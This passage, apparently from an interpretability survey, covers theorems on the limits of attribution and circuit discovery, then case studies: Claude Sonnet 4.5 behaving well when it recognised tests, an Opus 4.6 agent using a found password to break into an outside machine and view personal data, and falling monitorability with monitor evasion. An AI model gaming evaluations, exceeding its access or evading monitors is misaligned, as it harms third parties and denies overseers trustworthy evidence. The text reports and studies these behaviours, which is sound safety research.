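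Success on a planted mechanism therefore shows that a method can find a mechanism of that size and type, planted in that way. To see why this matters for a clean result, suppose that half of all models let names influence their summaries, and that an audit wrongly flags 20% of the others. If the audit detects 95% of the biased models, the chance that a model with a clean result is biased is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.05}{0.5\times0.05+0.5\times0.8}\approx 6\%.$$

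If it detects 95% of planted biases but only 40% of natural ones, the miss rate for natural biases is 0.6 instead of 0.05, and the chance rises to 43%. An auditor can measure only the detection rate for planted biases by testing on models with planted biases.

Estimating the second requires natural biases already confirmed by other means. Name swaps can confirm such a bias by showing whether a model's decisions change. An internal method that claims to detect the dependence on names should flag the same models, but swaps can't test its explanation of how the name had its effect.

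## Mathematical results on the limits of explanation

Experiments on known models can show that a method failed in certain cases, while a proof can show that it must fail on some model, however carefully anyone applies it. The theorems concern explanations that are short, unique or quick to find, and each rests on assumptions that a language model may not meet. No proof can rule out explanation altogether, because a record of every operation in the forward pass is always available and correct.

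### When attribution scores are no better than a coin toss

Suppose someone sees only the attribution score of one feature and wants to know whether a small increase in that feature would raise or lower the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for a large class of methods the score may be no help at all. The class contains methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores $\Phi_j$ add up to the difference between the output and the average output on a baseline:

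$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x)-\mathbb E\,f(X_{\text{baseline}}).$$

It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Both properties hold for integrated gradients and for SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

A model with one feature is enough to show the problem. Let the feature's value be 2 and the baseline 0. Completeness then fixes the score at $f(2)-f(0)$, whatever $f$ does in between. Compare

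$$f_A(x)=\frac x2,\qquad f_B(x)=\begin{cases}2x & x\le 1\\ 3-x & x>1.\end{cases}$$

Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at $x=2$, so both get a score of 1. But a small increase in $x$ raises the output of $f_A$ and lowers that of $f_B$. Anyone who sees only the score can't distinguish the two functions, so if they answer "it rises" with probability $p$, they are right about $f_A$ with probability $p$ and about $f_B$ with probability $1-p$.

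The theorem states this for any two behaviours near $x$. Let specificity be the lowest probability of a right answer over all models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity the lowest over all models with the second. For every rule that uses only the scores,

$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1,$$

which a coin toss also achieves. To prove it, Bilodeau and colleagues take any behaviour near $x$ and any score, and build a function that behaves this way near $x$ and bends further out until the score comes out right. This requires a baseline with some values outside the neighbourhood of $x$, and a class of models that includes piecewise linear functions, which neural networks with ReLU units can represent. The features must be continuous, though the argument extends to discrete features with enough values.

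This is a worst-case result, since a rule fails if it is wrong about a single pair of models. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied an average case, the functions $ax^n-x$ with $a$ drawn at random, where the sign of the score gave the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time, which is poor but better than chance. They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard table or image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables, but no method clearly beat chance on images. None of the networks was a language model, so the experiments don't measure how often scores on words mislead.

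Methods that are not complete escape the theorem. They include plain gradients and occlusion, both of which had some success at flagging biased hate-speech verdicts. A gradient is exactly right about small enough changes. For larger ones, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly. Suppose the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of the feature, and the question is whether moving the feature by up to $\delta$ can change the output by $\varepsilon$. With $n$ random trials, the chance of detecting such a change is at least

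$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n .$$

If the fraction is 0.1, 22 trials give a 90% chance. For a name, the equivalent is to swap it for another and run the model again.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that when features carry nearly the same information, a ranking of them cannot be faithful to the model, stable across retraining and free of ties all at once. For example, training can produce two equally accurate models, one of which relies more on an applicant's first name and the other on the pronouns in her references. A faithful ranking without ties would have to differ between the two models, so it could not be stable. Allowing ties removes the contradiction. The result limits what a ranking can show about retrained versions of a model, but a single fixed model may still have a correct ranking.

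### Two circuits for one logic gate

Circuits describe more of the computation than scores do, but they need not be unique either. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on logic gates and checked every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same network's behaviour, and that several algorithms could match it equally well.

A network with four hidden units shows how this happens. Let $a=1$ if an applicant is a woman and $b=1$ if most people in the occupation are women. The network flags a mismatch, which is the logic gate "exclusive or". Its units are

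$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1),\quad h_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b),\quad h_4=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a),$$

and it raises the flag if $h_1-2h_2+h_3+h_4$ is greater than ½.

| Applicant and job | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | $h_4$ | $h_1-2h_2$ | $h_3+h_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, surgeon (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Man, nurse (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Woman, surgeon (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
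| Woman, nurse (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a researcher sets $h_3$ and $h_4$ to zero, the first two units still give the right answer in all four cases. The last two units also do so when the first two are set to zero. Of the 16 possible subsets of units, six work, and these two pairs are the smallest. The pairs also suggest different algorithms. The first pair checks that at least one of the two facts is true but not both. The second pair has one rule for women in men's occupations and another for men in women's occupations.

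A developer who finds only the second pair might delete $h_3$, expecting the network to stop flagging women who apply to be surgeons. The network would still flag them, because $h_1$ is enough to raise the flag.

Even a single unit can be interpreted in more than one way. In the first pair, $h_1$ might represent how many of the two facts are true, or only whether at least one is. Copying values of $h_1$ and $h_2$ between runs of this circuit can't distinguish these interpretations, because counts of 1 and 2 always lead to the same decision.

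*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls the existence of several circuits for one behaviour perhaps the greatest challenge in circuit discovery. Multiple circuits are unavoidable when a network has redundant routes and a circuit only has to reproduce the output. A stricter test can help, such as the completeness test for the indirect object circuit, which removes the same parts from the circuit and the full model. This test would reject both pairs. For example, removing $h_1$ and $h_2$ disables the first circuit but not the network. The statement "the network computes the answer in two ways, and either is enough" is true and complete, but finding it took a search through every subset.

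### Maps that can fit almost any algorithm

Swap tests like those in the benchmark, which copy an algorithm's variable from one run into another, depend on locating that variable in the network. It may be spread over many activations, so researchers first translate the state with a reversible function $\varphi$, called an alignment map. If $\varphi(h)=(v,w)$, where $v$ stands for the variable and $w$ for everything else, the altered state is

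$$h'=\varphi^{-1}(v_{\text{source}},\,w_{\text{base}}).$$

The map $\varphi$ can itself do the computation that a claim attributes to the network. Suppose a layer has only copied the two facts about an applicant, so that $h=(a,b)$, but someone claims that it has already detected the mismatch. They can choose $\varphi$ so that $v$ is 1 if $a$ and $b$ differ and 0 otherwise, and $w=a$. The state for a male nurse then has $v=1$, and the state for a female nurse is $(v,w)=(0,1)$. Copying $v$ from the first into the second gives $(1,1)$, which maps back to a female surgeon. The network flags her, as the claim predicts, and every other swap also gives the predicted result, even though $\varphi$ compared $a$ with $b$ and the layer did not.

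Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this is possible for any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs produce different states at every layer.
- At every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
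- The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, some map $\varphi$ always lets the network pass every swap test, as long as the swapped values come from runs on actual inputs. This map can act as a lookup table. Since each state identifies its input, $\varphi$ can assign to it the values the algorithm's variables would have for that input. When a swap creates a combination of values that no input produces, $\varphi^{-1}$ can send it to a state with the required output. The third condition guarantees that such a state exists.

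The conditions are plausible. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost surely holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, though language models seem able to produce every token in practice.

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. In the experiments, researchers could often learn one. On the indirect object task, flexible maps matched an algorithm to Pythia models with 31 and 70 million parameters that had never learned the task, and matched it perfectly to the random models already described. These models don't solve the task, so the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers. For one algorithm on a different task, a map that should have located a copy of the first input stayed near 50% accuracy, apparently because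 it was not flexible enough.

The natural response to the theorem is to restrict the maps. Linear maps can only rotate or reflect the state, so they can't compare $a$ with $b$ themselves. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's ability and approached 100% only at the end of training, while the most flexible maps scored near 100% throughout. The linear results are therefore more informative, and the theorem doesn't undermine edits along single directions, such as the J-lens swaps or the hiring edits.

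A map restricted to be linear would miss information stored non-linearly, and there is good evidence that networks store some information this way. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible the map should be. Researchers had the same dispute about large probes and never settled it. A successful swap is evidence about a network only when combined with an assumption about how the network stores information.

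### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and therefore about $2\times10^{43}$ possible sets of heads. That is too many to test one by one, but an efficient method might find a circuit without testing most of them. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied whether such methods exist for multi-layer perceptrons, which are simpler than transformers. They proved that the search is intractable for many kinds of circuit, and often remains so even when an approximate answer is enough.

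Proofs of this kind build a known hard problem into a network. For example, suppose each hidden unit stands for a person who can cover certain topics, and the output is 1 only if the active units together cover every topic. The smallest set of units that keeps the output at 1 is the smallest group of people who can cover every topic. Finding that group is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. A fast method for solving every case of it would also make it possible to quickly solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast solution.

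Automated searches avoid the difficulty by accepting a circuit that may not be the smallest. The circuit they find can therefore depend on the order of the search. In the mismatch network, a search that deletes units one at a time returns $h_3$ and $h_4$ if it tests $h_1$ first, and $h_1$ and $h_2$ if it tests $h_4$ first. ACDC deletes connections one at a time, so its result can also depend on the order.

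Adolfi and colleagues also proved that some more modest searches are feasible. For example, a researcher can list a model's connections and look for a point where removing everything before it leaves the behaviour intact but removing one more connection destroys it. Repeatedly halving the search range finds such a point in at most 17 tests, even with 80,581 connections. The remaining connections form a working circuit with at least one connection that it needs, although it may include thousands that it doesn't.

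These are worst-case results too. Training may produce networks whose circuits are much easier to find than those in the proofs. The results also apply only to finding the smallest circuit, and a researcher may be satisfied with a small one. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents a search method that finds circuits with proven guarantees and has been applied to vision models.

### A formal check on learned features

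An SAE or transcoder that replaces part of a model can depart from the original on inputs that nobody tested. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) offers a way to calculate a limit on how far. Its formal result is that the checking procedure is sound. Despite the title, it doesn't prove that mechanistic interpretability must fail.

For a transcoder, let $f(h)=\mathrm{MLP}(h)-\mathrm{TC}(h)$ be the error at state $h$, and for an SAE let it be $h-\mathrm{SAE}(h)$. Let $\mathcal H$ be a box, meaning that each number in the state has its own allowed range. A replacement is $\delta$-equivalent to the model on $\mathcal H$ if

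$$\|f(h)\|_\infty\le\delta\quad\text{for every }h\in\mathcal H,$$

where the left side is the largest error in any single coordinate. The proposition states that whenever the procedure certifies a value of $\delta$, this inequality holds. It also states that the running time grows at most in proportion to $d^2m$, where $d$ is the length of the residual stream's vectors and $m$ the number of features.

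The proof works because no step underestimates the possible error. Suppose an MLP returns $h$ and its transcoder returns $0.9h$, with $h$ between 1 and 2. Taken separately, the outputs lie between 1 and 2 and between 0.9 and 1.8, so the error can't exceed 1.1. The procedure also uses the fact that both outputs come from the same $h$, which lowers the limit to 0.2. In real networks, the calculated limit is still higher than the largest possible error, so a failure to certify $\delta$ doesn't prove that the error exceeds $\delta$.

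The experiments tested five open models on sentences from Wikipedia. Ladner and Althoff replaced one word before a chosen target word with a synonym or had a language model rephrase the whole sentence. They built a box around the resulting states and searched it for the point where the 20 strongest features differed most from the original ones. The table gives the overlap in the worst layer, as the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either set.

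| Model | SAE, one synonym | SAE, rephrased | Transcoder, one synonym | Transcoder, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.37 | 0.12 | – | – |

An overlap of 0.62 corresponds to about 15 shared features out of 20, and 0.05 to about two. The drops of 73% and 95% that Ladner and Althoff highlight both come from GPT-2's SAE, the worst case in the table.

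The search covered every point in the box, including states that no sentence produces, so these figures don't show that an ordinary rewording would change the features a reader sees. For example, if two paraphrases lead to the states (0, 0) and (1, 1), their box also contains (0, 1). In the paper's main example, the permitted rewording changes "someone" to "somebody" in a request about culturing a sample. The search found a point in the box where the request loses its biological features and would pass a safety check, but the example contains no actual sentence that would have this effect.

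Some of the change in the features may be correct. Ladner and Althoff acknowledge that a faithful set of features should change if the model's computation changes. GPT-2 predicted a different next token in 21% of the cases where one word was replaced with a synonym.

The bounds on reconstruction error are stronger evidence. In all the models, both the certified upper limit and the largest error the search found increased in later layers, so overly conservative limits can't fully explain the increase. Retraining GPT-2's SAE at layer 6 against worst cases lowered the typical certified limit by about 90%, but the procedure could still guarantee the survival of only two or three of the 20 strongest features. For very small boxes, retraining raised the typical limit from 11 to 30.

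This limit applies to particular replacements, and better training can reduce it. A small $\delta$ wouldn't show that the features' labels are right or that the dictionary has a feature for everything the model represents.

### Proving that a name never matters

A procedure of this kind could in principle certify that an output stays the same when the name changes. Exact answers are out of reach in general, because checking such properties of neural networks is NP-hard, as Ladner and Althoff note. The argument is short for names. Let $a$ be 1 for Maria and 0 for Thomas, let $y_1,\dots,y_n$ be yes-or-no facts about the applicant, and let $\psi$ be any logical formula in those facts. A network can compute

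$$\text{output}=a \text{ AND } \psi(y_1,\dots,y_n).$$

The name matters for some application exactly when some combination of facts makes $\psi$ true. Deciding whether such a combination exists is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of a hard problem. Unless satisfiability has a fast algorithm, no method can quickly decide for every network whether its output depends on the name. This limit applies to swapping names, scoring words and tracing circuits.

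The limit is much more severe for someone who can only run the model. With 40 facts there are about 1.1 trillion possible applications, and $\psi$ may be true for just one of them. Swapping the name in a million random applications would have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. Someone who can read the network may do far better. For example, if $\psi$ requires a fact to be both true and false, they can prove in one line that it is never true.

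It is unknown whether trained language models resemble the easy cases or the hard ones. Current procedures are also far from checking a whole model. Ladner and Althoff certify one layer at a time, and at layer 6 of GPT-2 their boxes are about five times too small to link the layers into a single proof. A proof about Maria's summary would have to link every layer, for every token the model might write.

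## Interpretability in the study of deployed models

Developers release models long before anyone could complete such a proof. They use interpretability to investigate narrower questions, such as whether they can trust a test result or why a model did something it shouldn't have. Some of the answers appear in system cards, which developers publish with a new model to describe its abilities and risks, and others appear in incident reports.

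### Did Claude Sonnet 4.5 behave well only because it recognised the tests?

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour on the model and found that the rate of such behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's explanation that the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one.

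Suppose a model recognises a share $q$ of the tests and never misbehaves in those, and misbehaves at a rate $m$ in the rest. Then

$$\text{observed rate}=(1-q)\,m .$$

A result of zero is consistent with both a model that never misbehaves ($m=0$) and one that recognises every test ($q=1$). More tests of the same kind can't distinguish them.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic therefore tried to lower $q$ by subtracting a vector for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, $h'=h-\alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. Researchers commonly build such a vector the same way as the gender direction in the hiring studies, but from texts that look like tests and texts that don't. With the vector subtracted, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved about 8% of the time.

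This is causal evidence that the perfect score depended on something the vector changes, but it does not estimate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. Nanda and colleagues write that the edit only partly solved the problem. If the model still recognised half of the tests, an observed 8% would mean that $m$ is 16%. The observed rate could also be too high, because an edit can damage a model's judgement in general. The natural control is to subtract unrelated vectors of the same length. The result also does not explain how recognising a test leads to a different action.

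People outside Anthropic can send Sonnet 4.5 similar tests and read its replies, but they can't subtract anything from its activations. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe Anthropic's experiment in their post but don't repeat it. Other researchers can try the method on open models.

In Vohra and Ravikiran's name swaps, the models usually recognised obvious pairs as a test of bias, so nobody knows how much the clean results depend on that recognition. Subtracting a test-recognition vector and repeating the swaps would help to answer this. Natural-language autoencoders could also help, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that these can identify evaluation awareness that the model doesn't put into words.

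### What Claude Opus 4.6 took its target to be

The second case, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), covers four real-world incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the environment connected.

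Anthropic found the incidents by searching text. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access, one of which contained the fourth. A wider search then covered roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. This is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test of a search. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time ($0.5^4$), and incidents that earlier searches had already found may be easier to find than others.

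The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model accidentally gave its target a duplicate IP address, which made the exercise impossible to complete. It tried and failed eight times to exit the task, then looked for another way to finish. It then used a password it had found in a file to break into an outside organisation's machine, and viewed one person's personal information.

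The investigators mainly wanted to know whether the model had treated the machine as part of the exercise. The model mentioned a possible unrelated victim in only 1% of its blocks of written reasoning, and these were clustered around one point in the run. When Anthropic questioned the model afterwards, it described the machine as built for the exercise 79% of the time and as a real machine that was still part of the exercise 21% of the time. It never called the organisation an unrelated third party.

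These figures all come from text the model wrote, which can omit what influenced a decision, as with religion in the loan applications. The evidence is therefore consistent with the model either never representing an outside victim or representing one without writing it down.

A transformer's activations follow from its weights and the text, so an investigator who has kept both can recompute the model's state at every step of the attack, even months later, with only small rounding differences. The investigator could then look for a representation of an outside victim at steps where the reasoning doesn't mention one. To find out whether the model used that representation, the investigator would have to strengthen it and see whether the model then abandons the attack.

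Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) covers four incidents, three that Anthropic had found by then and one that the UK AI Security Institute reported. It attributes them to a failure of operational security and two problems in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Both terms describe patterns of behaviour, not the mechanisms that produce them. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents independently.

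### Less of the reasoning is on the page

Reading transcripts works only as long as they contain the reasoning that matters. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December), writes that this is becoming less true and gives it as a reason for new work on internals. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This doesn't show that the model is concealing anything, but people reading its transcripts may not see the steps it can do without writing them out.

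OpenAI reports a similar trend in monitorability, which is how well someone can detect what a model is doing from its outputs and written reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card for GPT-6 Astra, which describes a "substantial decrease" compared with previous models. Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, so the drop is probably not just because Astra writes less.

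OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds some important qualifications. The finding that Astra-class models could evade a monitor comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade it. OpenAI has seen no evidence of the model hiding reasoning inside ordinary, seemingly unrelated text, and thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need less reasoning. In its alignment tests, Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. A model can behave better and be harder to check at the same time, although the better behaviour is then itself harder to verify. (OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi, in *AI #197*, calls the latest frontier model.)

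The architecture may make the problem worse. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped transformer, which sends the state through the same layers several times before it produces a token. With 60 layers and four passes, that makes 240 steps of computation per token. The experts who spoke to Fortune worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might extend the technique until nobody could read the steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

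Looping would also complicate the internal methods. Layer 20 would have four different states, one per pass, and a lens for that layer might need a separate fit for each. Barez and colleagues list as an open problem whether methods transfer beyond transformers at all.

### Two laboratories change their aims

In December 2025 Nanda and colleagues announced that their team had stopped pursuing the complete reverse-engineering of neural networks. A year later Lindsey described a substantial shift at Anthropic. The team's main goal had been to decompose models fully into interpretable parts, but it now favours research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He names two priorities, which are monitoring for misalignment that models don't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also continues basic research on model cognition and on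 how training generalises.

The DeepMind team's reasons come largely from its experience with sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. The error fell but stayed above zero, and nobody could say what the improvement meant in practice. The team learned far more from trying to use the features, as in its test on detecting harmful intent.

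Nanda and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a proxy task, an objective task with clear feedback where success would be evidence of progress towards the final goal. They also recommend trying simple methods first. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) points to the Sonnet 4.5 case, where subtracting one vector worked better than more complex methods. The team claims that near-complete understanding still looks far out of reach and that partial understanding has already been useful, but not that ambitious work is useless or should stop.

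The most general objection came from a commenter on the post, who argued that nobody can say in advance what a major discovery will be good for. The commenter asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to justify their work by its expected effects within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps. Historical examples don't settle the disagreement, because people remember the open-ended projects that succeeded and forget the rest.

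*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that work on internals takes more resources than prompting or reading outputs, and that if it has to beat those methods on a metric, work will survive because it scored well, whether or not it produced any understanding. AxBench gives this some support, because prompting beat SAE features at steering. But prompting can't show whether a model represents something it doesn't mention.

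*Balancing rigor and utility* objects that the DeepMind framework doesn't explain how researchers would notice that a proxy task had stopped tracking the real goal. The case of Sonnet 4.5 illustrates the danger, because Anthropic's alignment tests were themselves a proxy and failed without warning. A score of exactly 0% looked suspicious enough to investigate, but a score of 3% might have passed for an improvement.

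### The case for a complete account

A steering vector can fix one test, but only after someone suspects the problem. A complete account is attractive because it would cover problems nobody thought of. Answering the question about Maria's name also requires such coverage.

Cammarata thinks this goal has become more realistic. If neurons are readable as they are, researchers can study the network directly and use AI agents to run experiments on its neurons and circuits at a scale no human team could manage. thezvi collected comments from OpenAI employees who described his essay as a historic moment, while one observer noted that interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, were calling it merely fine. thezvi thinks the work is important but doesn't show that interpretability will soon be solved.

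Anthropic hasn't entirely given up the older goal of reading a network like a computer program. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) describes this hope. An attribution graph explains what a model does on one prompt, whereas the weights apply to every prompt, so an explanation of the weights would be general.

The obstacle is that some weights between features may serve no purpose. In the earlier example of superposition, with directions for French text, nursing and chess, a later unit that reads the nursing direction receives

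$$v_1\cdot v_2=-\tfrac12$$

from a French text of strength 1. Anyone reading the weights would find a rule that French suppresses nursing. The model may never have needed that rule. It follows from squeezing three directions into two dimensions. Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections between features went unused over millions of tokens, because the two features were never active at the same time.

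To study interference in a model small enough to examine thoroughly, Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer and scored its connections in two ways. One score measures how much a connection affects the output, and the other measures whether that effect helps or harms. If the scores can identify interference reliably, removing it might leave the circuits that the model really uses. A one-layer model is far simpler than Claude Mythos 5.2, which helps explain why Lindsey's team has other priorities. Turner and colleagues also assume that neurons are polysemantic, which Cammarata disputes, so people who share the ambitious goal disagree about which units to use to describe a network.

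### Six orientations

The November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues covers the methods in all these disputes and examines whether understanding how models work makes them safer. It divides research into six orientations. The examples in the table are illustrations and don't come from the survey.

| Orientation | Aim | Work of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Safety interventions, judged on proxy tasks | Subtracting the evaluation-awareness vector from Sonnet 4.5 |
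| Ambitious | Complete mechanistic understanding | Separating useful weights from interference in a one-layer model |
| Developmental | How models learn | Following a neuron as it grows from "iy" to "do it yourself" |
| Across time | The causes of a model's behaviour | Tracing an unwanted action back to training |
| Introspective | Models that interpret themselves | A copy of a model describing its activations in words |
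| Automated | Discovery at scale | AI agents that write and test descriptions of neurons |

The scheme includes much research that the argument between pragmatic and ambitious approaches leaves out. Anthropic's search for root causes belongs mostly to the fourth orientation, since neither a better steering vector nor a full circuit diagram would by itself reveal which training data produced a behaviour. The orientations also overlap. Cammarata's programme, for example, is ambitious in its goal, developmental in much of its evidence and automated in its method.

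Barez and colleagues treat mechanistic interpretability as one method among several and devote a section to its risks. These include false confidence from a partial or wrong explanation, failure once a model is in use, exploitation by attackers, and time taken from other research. False confidence is the most serious risk for an audit of names, because it could lead an employer to skip the name swaps that would have found the problem.

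### What remains unsettled, and what has matured

Barez and colleagues write that the field's scope and standards are still evolving, and they cite recent calls for falsifiable, reproducible claims. In late 2026 they proposed a common evaluation framework with five dimensions, but it is not yet a standard. Their overview of methods uses colour to distinguish formally published work from work that has not been peer reviewed. Many of the results on Claude come from Anthropic's own website, and most other researchers cannot repeat them because the model's weights are closed.

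Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an overview for general readers, reports that different teams mapped the features of the same model and got different results. It also describes features that looked precise but turned out to be vague, such as one labelled "God" that might respond to any awe-inspiring text.

The Jacobian lens has had a better start. A post on the forum LessWrong introduced a variant called the R-lens, which uses layer-wise relevance propagation in the backward pass and aims to be more faithful in early layers. In October, Anthropic published a further version, the J++ lens, which incorporates that improvement. The original lens gives equal weight to every position in its average, including positions with very noisy gradients. The new one sorts the activations at a layer into clusters, computes a Jacobian $J_k$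 for each, and combines them with learned weights $w_k$:

$$J_{++}=\sum_k w_k J_k .$$

In practice the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. Since the result is still one matrix per layer, researchers can use it wherever they used the old lens. Anthropic reports that the new lens finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either predecessor, but asks readers to treat this finding as preliminary. Outsiders can check this because Anthropic released the code and the fitted lenses, and a public demonstration runs on the open model Qwen3.6-27B.

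Barez and colleagues have also released notebooks that reproduce key findings from the methods they survey. Researchers who read a model's activations now routinely intervene on them as well, and the DeepMind team published its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders in enough detail for others to learn from them. Developers also use internal evidence in decisions about models they are about to release. With Sonnet 4.5, the edit changed Anthropic's interpretation of a safety test before release.
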